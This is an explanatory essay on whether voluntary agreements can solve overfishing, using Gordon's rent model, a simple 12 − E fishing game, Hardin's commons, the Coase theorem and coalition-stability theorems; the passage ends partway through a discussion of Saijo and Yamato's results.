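# Can Voluntary Solutions to Overfishing Be Ruled Out in Principle?

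## The fishing problem in numbers

In economics, overfishing means putting more boats, gear and labour into a fishery than would give its users the greatest profit. It can happen without endangering the stock. It usually occurs in a common-pool resource, which is hard to keep people out of and where each user's take leaves less for the others. Pastures and oil fields can have the same two features. A fishery is open access when no one can be kept from fishing in it.

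Overfishing destroys rent, the profit a fishery yields after all the costs of fishing, including the wages its crews could have earned ashore. Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation reflected the fact that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent".

### How open access destroys rent

The Canadian economist Howard Scott Gordon came to the theory through fieldwork. In the summer of 1951, he surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island for the Canadian government. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) recount in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* that lobster landings there had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had gone up substantially. Too many people were splitting the same catch, and they earned little.

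Gordon's explanation, first drawn as a graph in 1953, is that newcomers decide whether to buy a boat by looking at the average catch, not at what their boat would add to the total. Suppose ten boats land fish worth 100 each, a boat costs 80 to run, and an eleventh would bring the average down to 95. The eleventh owner lands 95, pays 80 and is 15 better off. But the fleet's total catch rises only from 1,000 to 1,045, so the extra boat adds fish worth 45 at a cost of 80. The other ten owners lose 5 each, which covers the shortfall of 35 and the newcomer's gain of 15. Since newcomers have no reason to care about the total, they keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of a boat and no rent is left.

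The 1954 article added a small algebraic model. The fish population P falls as the total catch L rises: P = a − bL, where a is the population without fishing. The catch depends on effort E and on how many fish there are: L = cEP. Each unit of effort costs q. Putting the first equation into the second gives

L = caE / (1 + cbE),

a catch that grows with effort, but ever more slowly. Take a case in which the first boats on an untouched stock land four times what they cost (ca = 4q). Profit is greatest when cbE equals 1, with half the fish still in the water. Free entry carries on until cbE equals 3. Effort has then tripled and the catch has grown by only half, while the stock is down to a quarter and the rent to zero. Gordon's equations contain no time. It was the biologist Milner Schaefer, as Parent and colleagues show, who in 1957 added a stock that grows and shrinks.

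Jens Warming, a Danish statistician who also taught economics, had already published much the same analysis in 1911, as Pacheco Coelho (2016) explains in *On “commons” and New Institutional Economics*. Warming compared fishing grounds with farmland. A farmer hires labourers until the last one produces just enough to cover his wage, and keeps the rest as rent. On a free fishing ground nobody collects the rent, so it goes to the fishermen as higher average earnings. These earnings attract more fishermen, until the rent pays for extra men who add less to the catch than their wages are worth. Warming noted that closed seasons and rules on mesh size can protect the fish without protecting the rent. To protect the rent, he wanted a licence fee or a tax. He proposed this before Arthur Pigou made his better-known case for corrective taxes, according to Eggert, in *Jens Warming (1931) on Open Access,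 Pigovian Tax, and Property Rights*.

Warming had little influence. The 1911 article was in Danish, and it recommended charges when fishermen's associations and most economists wanted freer access. A second article, in 1931, defended an old Danish right that let shore owners charge fishers for setting eel traps off their land. Parliament abolished the right in 1955.

In a 1919 report on Alaskan salmon, the American government biologists Gilbert and O'Malley explained why no single canner could protect the streams. Whatever one canner spared for spawning, they wrote, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans" (quoted in Karpoff 2021, *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*). They suggested leasing or assigning the fishing rights.

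### The 12 − E model

Gordon's newcomers are so many that none of them affects the average. Agreements, though, are usually between a countable number of fishers or states, and for those a different model is handier. Let n fishers share one stock for one season. Fisher i chooses an effort eᵢ, which it is easiest to think of as a number of boats (fractions allowed). E is everyone's total. Each boat earns 12 − E after costs, so fisher i's profit is

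eᵢ(12 − E).

For example, the 12 results if a boat lands fish worth 20 − E and costs 8 to run, including wages.

The fishery's total profit is E(12 − E) = 36 − (E − 6)², which reaches its maximum of 36 when total effort E is 6. A single owner would therefore send out 6 boats, as would n fishers who acted together and split the profit equally, each earning 36/n.

Now let them choose separately. Write O for the effort of all the others. Fisher i's profit is eᵢ(12 − O − eᵢ), and it is greatest when

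eᵢ = (12 − O)/2.

Rearranging gives eᵢ = 12 − E. The right-hand side is the same for every fisher, so they all choose the same effort. Summing over n fishers gives E = n(12 − E), so E = 12n/(n + 1) and each fisher sends out 12/(n + 1) boats. Each boat earns 12 − E, which also equals 12/(n + 1), so each fisher's profit is 144/(n + 1)².

These choices form the model's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one gains by changing only their own.

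| Fishers | Total effort, separate | Profit per fisher, separate | Profit per fisher, joint | Whole fishery's rent, separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 18 | 32 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| 6 | 10.29 | 2.94 | 6 | 17.63 |
| 11 | 11 | 1 | 3.27 | 11 |
| 100 | 11.88 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.41 |

Two fishers lose a ninth of the possible rent, and eleven lose more than two thirds. If the eleven fished jointly, each could more than triple their profit. As more fishers enter, the total rent of the fishery, 144n/(n + 1)², falls towards zero and total effort rises towards 12, where a boat makes no profit. This limit is Gordon's open access. When a boat costs 8, a fleet of 6 lands fish worth 84 at a cost of 48, and a fleet of 12 lands fish worth 96 at a cost of 96. The catch peaks at ten boats, which land fish worth 100, and extra boats beyond that reduce it. This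 cannot happen in Gordon's equations, but Warming had warned of it in 1931.

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025) start with games that have so many players that no one person's choice changes the total. Purely self-interested fishers in these games overuse the stock. Dayanıklı and Laurière add that many real fisheries are not overused, and suggest as one explanation that fishers have a mixture of selfish and cooperative motives.

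The direction of these results is more dependable than their size. *The Tragedy of the Commons from a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Diekert 2012) describes a model in which the stock changes over time and two identical fishers are enough to destroy the entire rent. If one has lower costs, some rent survives, because the lower-cost fisher fishes the stock down until the other quits, then keeps it at that level to prevent the other from returning. The table's mild loss for two fishers and its equal treatment of all fishers therefore both come from the particular model used.

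### What each fisher leaves out of the sum

When a fisher adds a boat, every other boat earns a little less. Economists call this an externality, which is a cost or benefit to others that a person does not count when deciding how to act. In the two-fisher case, each has 4 boats out, and neither could gain by sending more or fewer. Suppose the first fisher leaves one boat in harbour. Total effort drops from 8 to 7, and each boat now earns 5 instead of 4. The first fisher's profit falls from 16 to 15. The second fisher still has 4 boats out and now earns 20 instead of 16.

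Restraint thus benefits all the other fishers, and the benefit is large compared with what the restrained fisher loses. But the others then add boats, which undoes part of the reduction. With the first fisher down to 3 boats, the second's best choice rises from 4 to 4.5, which lifts the second's profit to 20.25 and cuts the first's to 13.5. In a larger fleet, the others undo more of the reduction. If one of eleven fishers quits and withdraws one boat, the other ten together add back about nine tenths of a boat. Each of them still ends up with a higher profit, 1.19 instead of 1. Under open access, newcomers would put back the whole boat, and this was the Alaskan canners' position. Karpoff calls the self-restraint of a single fisher noble but futile, which is right where entry is free but somewhat too strong where the number of fishers is fixed.

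An outcome is efficient if no change would help someone without hurting anyone else. In this model, an outcome is efficient only if total effort is 6. At any other total, scaling everyone's effort by the same proportion to reach 6 would increase the earnings of everyone who fishes. The outcome is therefore inefficient when two or more people fish separately. This is a market failure, meaning an inefficient outcome of free individual choice.

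Warming's tax would fix this. The fee should equal the difference between what the average boat earns and what the last boat adds to the fishery's profit, measured at the number of boats that maximizes that profit. At 6 boats, the average boat earns 6 and the last adds nothing, so the fee is 6 per boat. New boats then enter only while 12 − E exceeds 6, so entry stops at 6 boats. But the rent of 36 goes to whoever collects the fee. The fishers earned nothing under open access and still earn nothing unless the collector returns some of the money. Without that, they have no reason to welcome the tax, even though it is efficient.

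### Hardin's argument, and whether it is a prisoner's dilemma

Most people know the problem from *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay in *Science*. Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly 1. The overgrazing causes a loss of about 1 as well, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he bears only a fraction of it. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all".

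Hardin credited the idea to William Forster Lloyd, who had lectured on it in the 1830s, and did not mention Gordon or the other fisheries economists, as Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out. Hardin extended the idea, using the pasture to illustrate an argument mainly about human population growth, with pollution as a further case. Hardin allowed that private property "or something formally like it" could avert the tragedy, and called for coercion where it could not. Readers took from the essay a general rule that people who share a resource will ruin it unless someone divides it up or forces them to stop.

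Game theorists have argued ever since over what sort of game Hardin described. The usual answer is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Ostrom, in *Reflections on the Commons*, describes the standard way to model Hardin's example as this game. A meadow can feed L animals for a season, and each of two herders cooperates by grazing L/2.

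Diekert wrote down Hardin's own numbers and found that defecting is not always best. If everyone keeps one cow, each herder earns 1. If one herder defects by adding a second cow, he earns almost 2 and the others earn slightly less than 1. If all defect, all earn 0. On these numbers, a herder who expects everyone else to defect should keep to one cow, since slightly less than 1 is better than 0. Universal ruin is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

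Carrozzo Magli, Della Posta and Manfredi (2021), in *The Tragedy of the Commons as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, replied that this treats "all the others" as if they were one player. In their model, each extra cow lowers every herder's payoff by 2/N in a group of N. With ten herders, one who adds a cow gains 1 and loses 0.2, whatever the others do. So every herder defects and earns 0, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

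The fishing model suggests that much of this dispute is about which choices the players may make. Here is one fisher's profit when two share the stock:

| Own effort | Other sends 3 | Other sends 4 | Other sends 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

If each of the two fishers can send only 3 or 4 boats, the game is a true prisoner's dilemma. Sending 4 earns more whether the other sends 3 (20 rather than 18) or 4 (16 rather than 15), yet when both send 4 they earn 16 each, and they would have earned 18 each by sending 3. If they can send only 3 or 5, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Sending 5 earns more against 3, but sending 3 earns more against 5 (12 rather than 10). Game theorists call this pattern chicken, and Diekert found it in Hardin's example of the cows.

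When fishers can choose any level of effort, a fisher's best choice depends on what the other does. If the other sends O boats, the best reply is (12 − O)/2, so the best number to send falls as the other sends more. It is 4.5 boats if the other sends 3, 3.5 if the other sends 5, and none if the other sends 12. The fishing problem is therefore not exactly a prisoner's dilemma, in which one choice is best whatever the other does. But it shares the most important feature, which is that people choosing separately end up with less than they could all have had.

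In the fishing model, restraint by others is a reason to fish more. This counts against the more hopeful comparison that Cole and Grossman (2008) make in *Institutions Matter* between the herders' problem and an assurance game, in which each player is content to hold back as long as the others do. Cole and Grossman also argue that herders, unlike the prisoners, can change the payoffs by making arrangements with one another, and this point still holds.

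### From a pattern to a claim of impossibility

Economists who accept Hardin's picture of the pasture still dispute his diagnosis. Karpoff attributes the problem to a lack of exclusive rights, and argues that it requires neither freedom nor a growing population, since two fishers racing for the best spot are enough to cause it. Confused terminology has made the argument harder to follow. Gordon wrote of "common property" where there was no property at all, which *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, in the magazine *Choices*, counts as Gordon's first mistake. Diekert also distinguishes common property from the absence of property, because common property often belongs to a definite group with its own rules about who may take what. Elinor Ostrom based a famous reply to Hardin on such groups.

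Both of Hardin's remedies work in the 12 − E model. A single owner chooses 6 boats, and an authority that can cap the fleet at 6 gets the same 36. This doesn't rule out a third remedy. Hardin's herdsmen and the separate fishers in the table have no way to make a deal, so they fail as people who choose alone. The claim that only ownership or force can help is much stronger, because it covers every agreement the fishers might have made and every way they might have kept it.

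Can anyone prove that no arrangement fishers are free to join or refuse will solve overfishing? If not, which voluntary arrangements solve it, and under what conditions?

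## What counts as voluntary, and what a proof of impossibility would need

A proof that no voluntary arrangement can work has to cover arrangements that nobody has thought of yet. For example, the two fishers in the 12 − E model could sign a contract, hire an umpire, or pay each other to stay ashore.

Economists deal with this by treating every possible arrangement as a mechanism, a set of rules that turns what participants say or do into an outcome and payments. Take a fishery, and specify what its fishers know, what they want and which promises someone will enforce. The claim of impossibility is then:

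For every voluntary mechanism M, and for every Nash equilibrium of M, the outcome is inefficient.

One mechanism with one efficient equilibrium refutes this. Proving it takes an argument that works for all mechanisms at once.

Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, quotes an impossibility theorem by McKelvey and Page about two parties in a dispute, such as one over pollution. Each party has private information, meaning facts about its own costs or gains that the other cannot observe. If their property rights are defined and enforced, no game they play has a fully efficient equilibrium. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a player however rich that player is. The proof may fail if any of these assumptions is dropped, so the assumptions matter as much as the conclusion.

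### How the wording changes the claim

Efficiency is a demanding standard. Two fishers earn 32 between them without an agreement and 36 with a perfect one. A pact that held the fleet to 7 boats would bring in 35 and recover three quarters of the loss, but it would still be inefficient. Proving that voluntary arrangements are useless would require the much stronger result that no equilibrium of any mechanism yields more than 32.

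It also matters whether the claim is about some equilibrium or every equilibrium. Suppose a contract limits each of the two fishers to 3 boats, but binds them only if both sign. If both sign, each earns 18 instead of 16, and neither gains by withdrawing. Neither signing is also an equilibrium, because a lone signature has no effect. The contract is therefore a counterexample to the claim that no equilibrium is efficient, although it does not guarantee success. A proof that every voluntary mechanism has at least one bad equilibrium would show only that agreements can fail.

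Impossibility claims also differ in how many fisheries they cover. One worked example is enough to show that some fishery has no voluntary solution. The claim that no fishery has one is false, since two fishers with a court and no secrets can sign the contract just described. The useful theorems are about classes of fisheries, such as those with many fishers or those where costs are private. With private costs, the same rules have to work for every combination of costs the fishers might have, which is much harder than finding a good contract for one known combination.

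### Alexander's lake

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander presented a popular version of the dispute in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017 with a note that it no longer completely reflected his views. In his example, a thousand identical fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700.

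The lake example is about pollution, but like overfishing, it involves an externality. It is a stricter case than the 12 − E model because it is a true prisoner's dilemma. An owner who disconnects a filter saves $300 and loses $1, whatever the other owners do.

Alexander's figures are consistent. When k farms run filters, a farm without one earns k dollars and a farm with one earns k − 300 dollars. Together, the farms earn 700k dollars.

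| Farms with filters | Profit with a filter | Profit without | Whole lake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | $0 | $0 |
| 600 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 999 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 1,000 | $700 | – | $700,000 |

In the story, an owner called Steve disconnects first and makes $999. Others copy him. By the time 400 filters are off, Steve is down to $600 and calls for a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999. The signatories earn $699 and gradually disconnect their filters again. Alexander concludes that a self-interested owner often does best by staying out while everyone else signs. In his solution, Steve declares himself King of the Lake and threatens force against anyone without a filter.

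The table shows two problems, one far more serious than the other. Mike's refusal to join costs the lake $700 out of $700,000. If the other 999 owners keep their filters on, the pact is strictly speaking inefficient, but it still achieves 99.9% of what is possible. Much more damage is done when signatories break their word, which they can do only because nobody enforces the pact. Mike's refusal still matters because all thousand owners would like to stay out while the others run their filters. Theorems about outsiders start from that incentive.

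Artir, who writes the blog Nintil, replied in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* and repeated the reply in *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ*. Artir proposes that the owners sign a contract that, much like a Kickstarter campaign, takes effect only if all thousand sign. A court would then fine anyone who switches off a filter. Each owner chooses between signing, which brings $700 if the others sign too, and refusing, which brings nothing. Nobody can get $999 by staying out, because the contract would then not take effect.

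Artir then considers a holdout who demands a payment P from each of the other owners before signing. The others end up with $700 − P each, and the holdout with $700 + 999P. The total is still $700,000, so the demand only changes how the money is divided. The others gain from the deal as long as P is below $700, the point at which the holdout takes everything.

This works for one holdout. But any owner can make such a demand, and if ten owners each ask everybody else for $80, an ordinary owner would have to pay $800 for a pact worth $700. The contract then fails even though everyone wanted it. The unanimity clause, which makes the contract void unless everyone signs, also has a problem. If Mike refuses, the other 999 could draw up a second pact without him and earn $699 each instead of nothing. If Mike expects that, he has no reason to sign the first one. The clause is a real threat only if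 the others can bind themselves not to make the second pact.

Artir also suggests that Alexander's pessimism depends on assuming that people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would help a lot. It would not be enough in the lake example if 95% selfish means that an owner values a dollar in someone else's pocket at five cents. A filter would then be worth about $51 to its owner, $1 for the direct benefit and $50 for the benefit to the 999 others, but it costs $300. Owners would have to value other people's dollars at about 30 cents before they ran filters without any agreement. An impossibility theorem should still state its assumptions about motives.

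### Three meanings of "voluntary"

Much of this dispute is about the definition of "voluntary". In the narrowest sense, an arrangement is voluntary if nobody enforces it, so it lasts only as long as each person finds it worth keeping. Alexander's pact is voluntary in this sense because its signatories can switch off their filters whenever they like.

Lawyers and most economists use "voluntary" more broadly, to include contracts. Nobody has to sign a contract, but a court will enforce it against those who do. Artir's conditional agreement is a contract in this sense, and Mike remains free to stay out and pollute. A contract has to satisfy voluntary participation, the condition that each person does at least as well by joining as by staying out.

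The broadest meaning of "voluntary" includes rules that bind people who never agreed to them, as long as the users make the rules and not a distant state. For example, a village might vote for a closed season and fine every boat that breaks it, including those of people who voted against it. Artir arrives at this meaning when he considers Mike, the holdout. He suggests the other owners could argue that the lake is common property "where rules can be imposed", and a court would have to decide whether Mike ever had a right to pollute. If the court ruled that he didn't, he would need a filter even if he signed nothing.

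Alexander would call this government. He imagines people founding a town on their own land, where every newcomer must join an association, obey its rules and pay its dues, and says they have simply reinvented it. Artir answers that homeowners' associations already do this and are not governments, and that builders can write such rules into the deeds of the houses they sell. On land, the arrangement can be entirely contractual, because one person starts out owning the whole site and every buyer agrees to the terms. An open-access fishery has no such first owner. Before anyone can set terms for entry, someone has to acquire the right to keep others out, and the people who used to fish there may not have agreed to that.

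Both men allow for a rule that binds Mike, but they disagree about whether it is a government. They still dispute whether a contract that binds only its signatories can be enough. Their main historical example, the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada, doesn't settle this. Alexander cites it as evidence that fishers do not restrain themselves. Artir replies that the government managed the fishery badly and had not allowed anyone to own it.

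Private property does not avoid the problem of definition either. In *The Tragedy of the Commons and the Myth of a Private Property Solution*, the legal scholar Amy Sinden separates two ideas that are often confused under the name "privatization". One is to divide a resource so that nobody's use affects anyone else's. The other is to let some effects on neighbours remain and rely on the owners to bargain over them. Alexander chose fish farms because dividing the lake would not work, as waste drifts across any boundary. That leaves bargaining, and Sinden thinks the conditions it requires rarely if ever exist in practice. She also argues that schemes such as tradable fishing quotas are government regulation, because the government still sets the total catch. On that view, only the trading of quotas is voluntary.

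### The Coase theorem

The best-known argument that bargaining works comes from the British economist Ronald Coase. Economists had usually followed Arthur Pigou in arguing that the owner of a smoky factory should be taxed or held liable for the damage. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase pointed out that protecting the neighbours from smoke harms the factory owner in turn. If bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would agree on whatever arrangement was worth most in total, whichever side the law favoured at the outset.

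In the 12 − E model, for example, a deal would give the two fishers 4 more units of profit to share, and if it costs nothing to agree, they have no reason not to make one. If the law instead gave the entire stock to one of them, that fisher would send out 6 boats, or let the other send some of the 6 for a fee. The fleet would still be 6 boats, and only the split of the 36 units of profit would change.

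Economists found this hard to accept at first. Medema recounts an evening in Chicago when Coase defended the idea to some of the leading economists of the day. George Stigler remembered the vote going from twenty to one against Coase to twenty-one to none in his favour, although Coase later said there had been no vote. Stigler named the result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook.

The Coase theorem has no standard statement, and Medema collects many that are inconsistent with one another. The version he considers valid has two parts. First, if people are rational and transaction costs are zero, they will reach an efficient outcome however the law initially distributes the rights. Second, for that outcome to be the same under every initial distribution, shifting wealth between people must also not change which outcome is efficient, and nobody can be too poor to pay what a right is worth to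 them.

Medema takes "transaction costs are zero" to include the assumptions that every right is fully specified, that people can compensate one another freely, and that information is free, so that everyone knows everything about everyone else. Coase used the case of free bargaining to show that Pigou's taxes would be unnecessary in the frictionless world where economists had justified them. He did not think this case described the real world, and he spent most of his article on the costs of coordination.

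For a fishery, the assumption about rights matters most. The theorem requires that people who stay out of a bargain can be denied its benefits, a point that Medema takes from Baliga and Maskin. Open access makes that impossible. Suppose eleven fishers have one boat each, and six of them pay the other five to stay ashore. Each remaining boat now earns 6 instead of 1, before the payments. That attracts newcomers, who aren't bound by the agreement and whom the six would have to pay off in turn.

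The Coase theorem is thus a counterexample to any claim that voluntary arrangements fail under all conditions. It does not contradict McKelvey and Page, who assume that the players have private information, because the theorem, on Medema's reading, assumes that they have none.

### Is an unsolved problem one not worth solving?

Some economists have gone further and argued that voluntary dealing cannot fail even when bargaining is expensive. Harold Demsetz treated the cost of making a deal like any other cost. Nobody calls it a market failure when fish stay in the sea because catching them would cost more than they would sell for. By the same reasoning, it isn't a market failure when people don't make an agreement because making it would cost more than it would bring in. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Demsetz criticized what he called the "Nirvana approach" of judging real markets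 against an imaginary world without such costs. Dixit and Olson gave the name "super Coase theorem" to the resulting doctrine that rational people always reach an efficient outcome, no matter how high transaction costs are.

Dahlman (1979), in *The Problem of Externality*, develops the argument in detail using a steelworks whose smoke dirties a neighbour's laundry. If a deal with the steelworks would cost the laundry owner more than clean linen is worth, putting up with the smoke is efficient, whether the cost grows with the size of the deal or is a fixed cost of setting it up. The argument is harder to defend when the owner puts up with the smoke because of a mistaken belief that a deal would be too expensive. Dahlman replies that the owner decided correctly on the information available, and that an observer who calls the decision a mistake is claiming to know better. He concludes that "if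 it exists it must be optimal", and admits that many economists will find this unpalatable.

Whether this is a discovery about the world depends on how we learn what the bargaining costs are. Suppose someone measures the cost of negotiating and policing the filter pact and gets $800 per farm per month. The pact is worth only $700 per farm, so the owners are right not to bother. This is an empirical finding, because the measurement could have come out differently and a cheaper pollution meter could overturn it. But if nobody measures anything, and we infer that the pact must cost more than $700 per farm because the lake is dirty and its owners are rational, the claim is true by definition. "Transaction cost" then means whatever prevented the deal, so no dirty lake could count as evidence against the claim.

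Medema finds the same problem throughout the literature. If transaction costs are just meetings and paperwork, the Coase theorem is false, because people can still bluff and hold out. Critics call the theorem a tautology if transaction costs include everything that can stop a deal. Some authors count free riding as a "voluntary transaction cost". Mike's refusal to sign would then be one of the costs of the pact, and a lake that stayed dirty because of it would be efficient. The charge of tautology doesn't trouble Medema, since everything one can prove follows from its assumptions. He treats the theorem as a benchmark for locating what goes wrong in practice, not as a prediction.

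Even measured costs don't always support Demsetz's conclusion, because the person who bears the cost of a deal may get only a small part of the gain. Suppose organizing the filter pact would take one owner $5,000 of work a month. The pact would bring the lake $700,000, but the organizer's share is only $700, so nobody organizes it. The cost is less than 1% of the gain, and a fee of $5 per farm would cover it. Dahlman treats large groups as only adding a setup cost, but here the setup cost is small, and the pact fails because one person would bear all of it. A defender could answer that collecting the fee is expensive too. That may be true, but unless the defender says how expensive, the argument is again true by definition.

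### The same standard for governments

Dahlman argued that pure theory cannot show that governments always handle externalities better than markets, or that markets always do better. People get the answer they want by choosing what to compare with. Nearly every real market fails when compared with a world without bargaining costs, but no market fails when compared with itself, with all its costs included. The useful comparison is between arrangements that could exist, and Dahlman wanted the government to act wherever it could reach a better outcome at a lower cost. Suppose a private pact on the lake would cost $800 per farm, but a public inspector could do the job for $100. Each farm could then clear $600, so the dirty lake is inefficient after all.

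The sceptical half of the argument has lasted better than this half. In a comment under Econlib's *Political Economy in Half a Lesson* (2023), the economist Pierre Lemieux, citing Dahlman and James Buchanan, argued that nobody can say an externality is suboptimal. But the same reasoning defends government policy just as well as it defends markets. If a foolish catch limit stays in force for decades, reforming it must cost more than the reform is worth. Anyone who calls unregulated overfishing efficient on these grounds must also accept that overfishing under regulation is efficient.

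Critics of voluntary arrangements can make the opposite mistake of comparing real fishers with an ideal regulator. Warming's fee of 6 per boat works because whoever sets it knows that profit peaks at 6 boats. Alexander's King of the Lake knows whose filter is off, costs nothing to keep and wants the water clean. Alexander does not need the King to be realistic, since he set out only to refute the view that free markets are certain to do better. But an impossibility theorem meant to justify regulation must put the regulator under the same limits as the fishers. If contracts fail in the theorem because fishers hide their costs, the regulator must not know those costs either, and if they fail because boats are expensive to watch, the regulator must also pay to watch them. Artir notes that states sharing a resource have the same problem with one another as fishers do.

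If a government and the signatories to a contract have the same knowledge, costs and motives, the one remaining difference is that the government can order Mike to run a filter, while the signatories have to get him to agree.

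## Proofs that a fisher can gain by staying out of an agreement

Economists have proved several theorems in which no contract of a given kind gives everyone a reason to join, even though everyone knows everything and a court enforces every promise. The proofs all start from the fact that an outsider benefits when those who sign restrain themselves.

### The stability test

Suppose three fishers share the stock in the 12 − E model. If all three join an agreement, they send out 2 boats each and earn 12 each. Now suppose one leaves, and the other two still decide jointly how many boats to send out. The pair and the outsider then act like two separate fishers. Each side sends out 4 boats, which earn 4 each, for a total of 16. The outsider keeps all 16, up from 12 under the agreement, while the two who stayed get 8 each.

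The two who stayed in the agreement also earn less than the 9 that each of the three would have earned with no agreement. Together they send 4 boats instead of 6, but the outsider responds by sending 4 instead of 3, which undoes half of their cut.

The calculation works for a coalition of any size. If m of the n fishers choose jointly, there are n − m outsiders, and so n − m + 1 separate decision makers. Each decision maker earns 144/(n − m + 2)², which the coalition has to divide among its m members. A member who leaves adds one more decision maker and earns 144/(n − m + 3)². No member gains by leaving if

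m ≤ ((n − m + 3)/(n − m + 2))².

When everyone has joined, the right-hand side is 2.25, so a full agreement can have two members but not three. With even one outsider, the right-hand side is at most 1.78, too small for a coalition of two. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The only stable coalition here is two fishers in a fishery of two.

| Fishers | Each, if all agree | One who leaves | Each of the rest, if they carry on | Each, with no agreement |
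| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 16 | 3.2 | 2.94 |
| 11 | 3.27 | 16 | 1.6 | 1 |

No division of the profit would keep all three fishers in the agreement. Any of them could get 16 by leaving, so it would take 48 to keep them all in, and the total profit is only 36.

Pintassilgo and Lindroos (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Straddling Stock Fisheries*, proved the same result for the Gordon–Schaefer model, the standard model in fisheries economics. A straddling stock is one that moves between a state's own waters and the high seas. The lecture slides *Cooperative and coalition games* set out the proof. A stock of size X grows by rX(1 − X/k) a year, where r is its maximum growth rate and k its size without fishing. The fleet catches qEX. In a steady state, growth equals catch, which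 gives X = k(1 − qE/r). If fish sell at price p and a unit of effort costs c, each unit earns

pqk(1 − qE/r) − c.

Like 12 − E, this falls linearly as E rises, so the two models differ only in their units. States first decide whether to join an organization open to all of them, then choose their effort. Pintassilgo and Lindroos found that full membership is stable only if there are two states. With three or more, the only equilibrium is for every state to fish separately.

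### What the stability test assumes

Both models treat all fishers as identical, but differences in cost can make agreement easier. Suppose the third fisher's boats cost 6 more to run than the others'. If this fisher left, it would earn nothing by sending boats against a coalition with 6 boats. The other two could still get 16 each by leaving, so it takes 32 to keep all three in, and the fishery yields 36 if they use only the cheaper boats. Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues (2010), in *Stability and success of regional fisheries management organizations*, studied differing costs by drawing each state's costs at random, 50,000 times for each number of states. According to the slides, a full agreement earned enough to pay every member what it could get by leaving in 78% of draws with three states, 10% with five, 2% with six, and essentially never with nine or ten.

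The order of moves also matters. Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2021), in *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, study what is in effect the 12 − E model on a smaller scale, but let the coalition choose before the outsiders do. The coalition then always sends out 6 boats, and each outsider responds with the number that earns it the most. With three fishers, one who stays out faces 6 boats, sends 3 and earns 9. Each fisher earns 12 in a full agreement, so the agreement is stable after all. A full agreement between four fishers is also stable, but only just, because a fisher earns 9 whether it stays or leaves.

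In larger groups, moving first achieves little. With eight fishers, Gilles and colleagues find that a coalition of five is stable. In the units of the 12 − E model, its members earn 1.8 each, compared with 1.78 if nobody cooperated, and the rent of the whole fishery rises from 14.2 to 15.75 out of a possible 36. The coalition must also keep to its chosen fleet after outsiders have sent their boats, even though it would then earn more by changing it. For example, if there is a single outsider and it has sent 3 boats, the coalition would earn more with 4.5 boats than with 6.

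The stability test also assumes that the remaining members keep the agreement going after one leaves. With three or four fishers, they would earn more by ending it. In the table, when one of three fishers leaves, the other two get 8 each if they continue and 9 each if they give up. A fisher who expects them to give up will stay, because staying earns 12 and leaving earns 9. With six or more fishers, the remaining members earn more by continuing together than by all fishing separately. A unanimity clause could still commit them in advance to ending the agreement if anyone leaves. In a model of the blue whiting fishery, Ekerhovd found that an agreement among all the coastal states was unstable under ordinary rules but stable under a unanimity rule.

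### Saijo and Yamato's theorems

The most general results come from the theory of public goods. A public good benefits everyone, including people who don't help pay for it. In 1977, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard designed a mechanism for funding public goods whose Nash equilibrium is efficient, and other economists soon found mechanisms that also leave everyone at least as well off as they would be without the public good. Many economists concluded that these mechanisms solved the free-rider problem, at least in theory. Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, objected that the mechanisms work only if everyone takes part, and that nobody had asked whether people would choose to.

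They therefore study a two-stage game. First, everyone decides at the same time whether to participate. Then the participants, knowing who else has joined, play the mechanism. People who stay out contribute nothing and enjoy whatever the participants provide. The mechanism satisfies voluntary participation if nobody gains by staying out when everybody else has joined. If the others could end up in several equilibria, Saijo and Yamato assume that a person who stays out expects the worst one, which makes the condition easier to satisfy.

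In one of their examples, two people can turn money into a public good, one for one. The first has 3 units of money and values an amount y of the good at 2 ln y. The second has 4 units and values it at 3 ln y. They use a Lindahl mechanism, which charges each person their own price per unit, set so that both want the same amount and their payments cover its cost. If both join, the first pays 2, the second pays 3, and they get 5 units of the good.

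| | Joins | Stays out while the other joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 1 + 2 ln 5 = 4.219 | 3 + 2 ln 3 = 5.197 |
| Second person | 1 + 3 ln 5 = 5.828 | 4 + 3 ln 2 = 6.079 |

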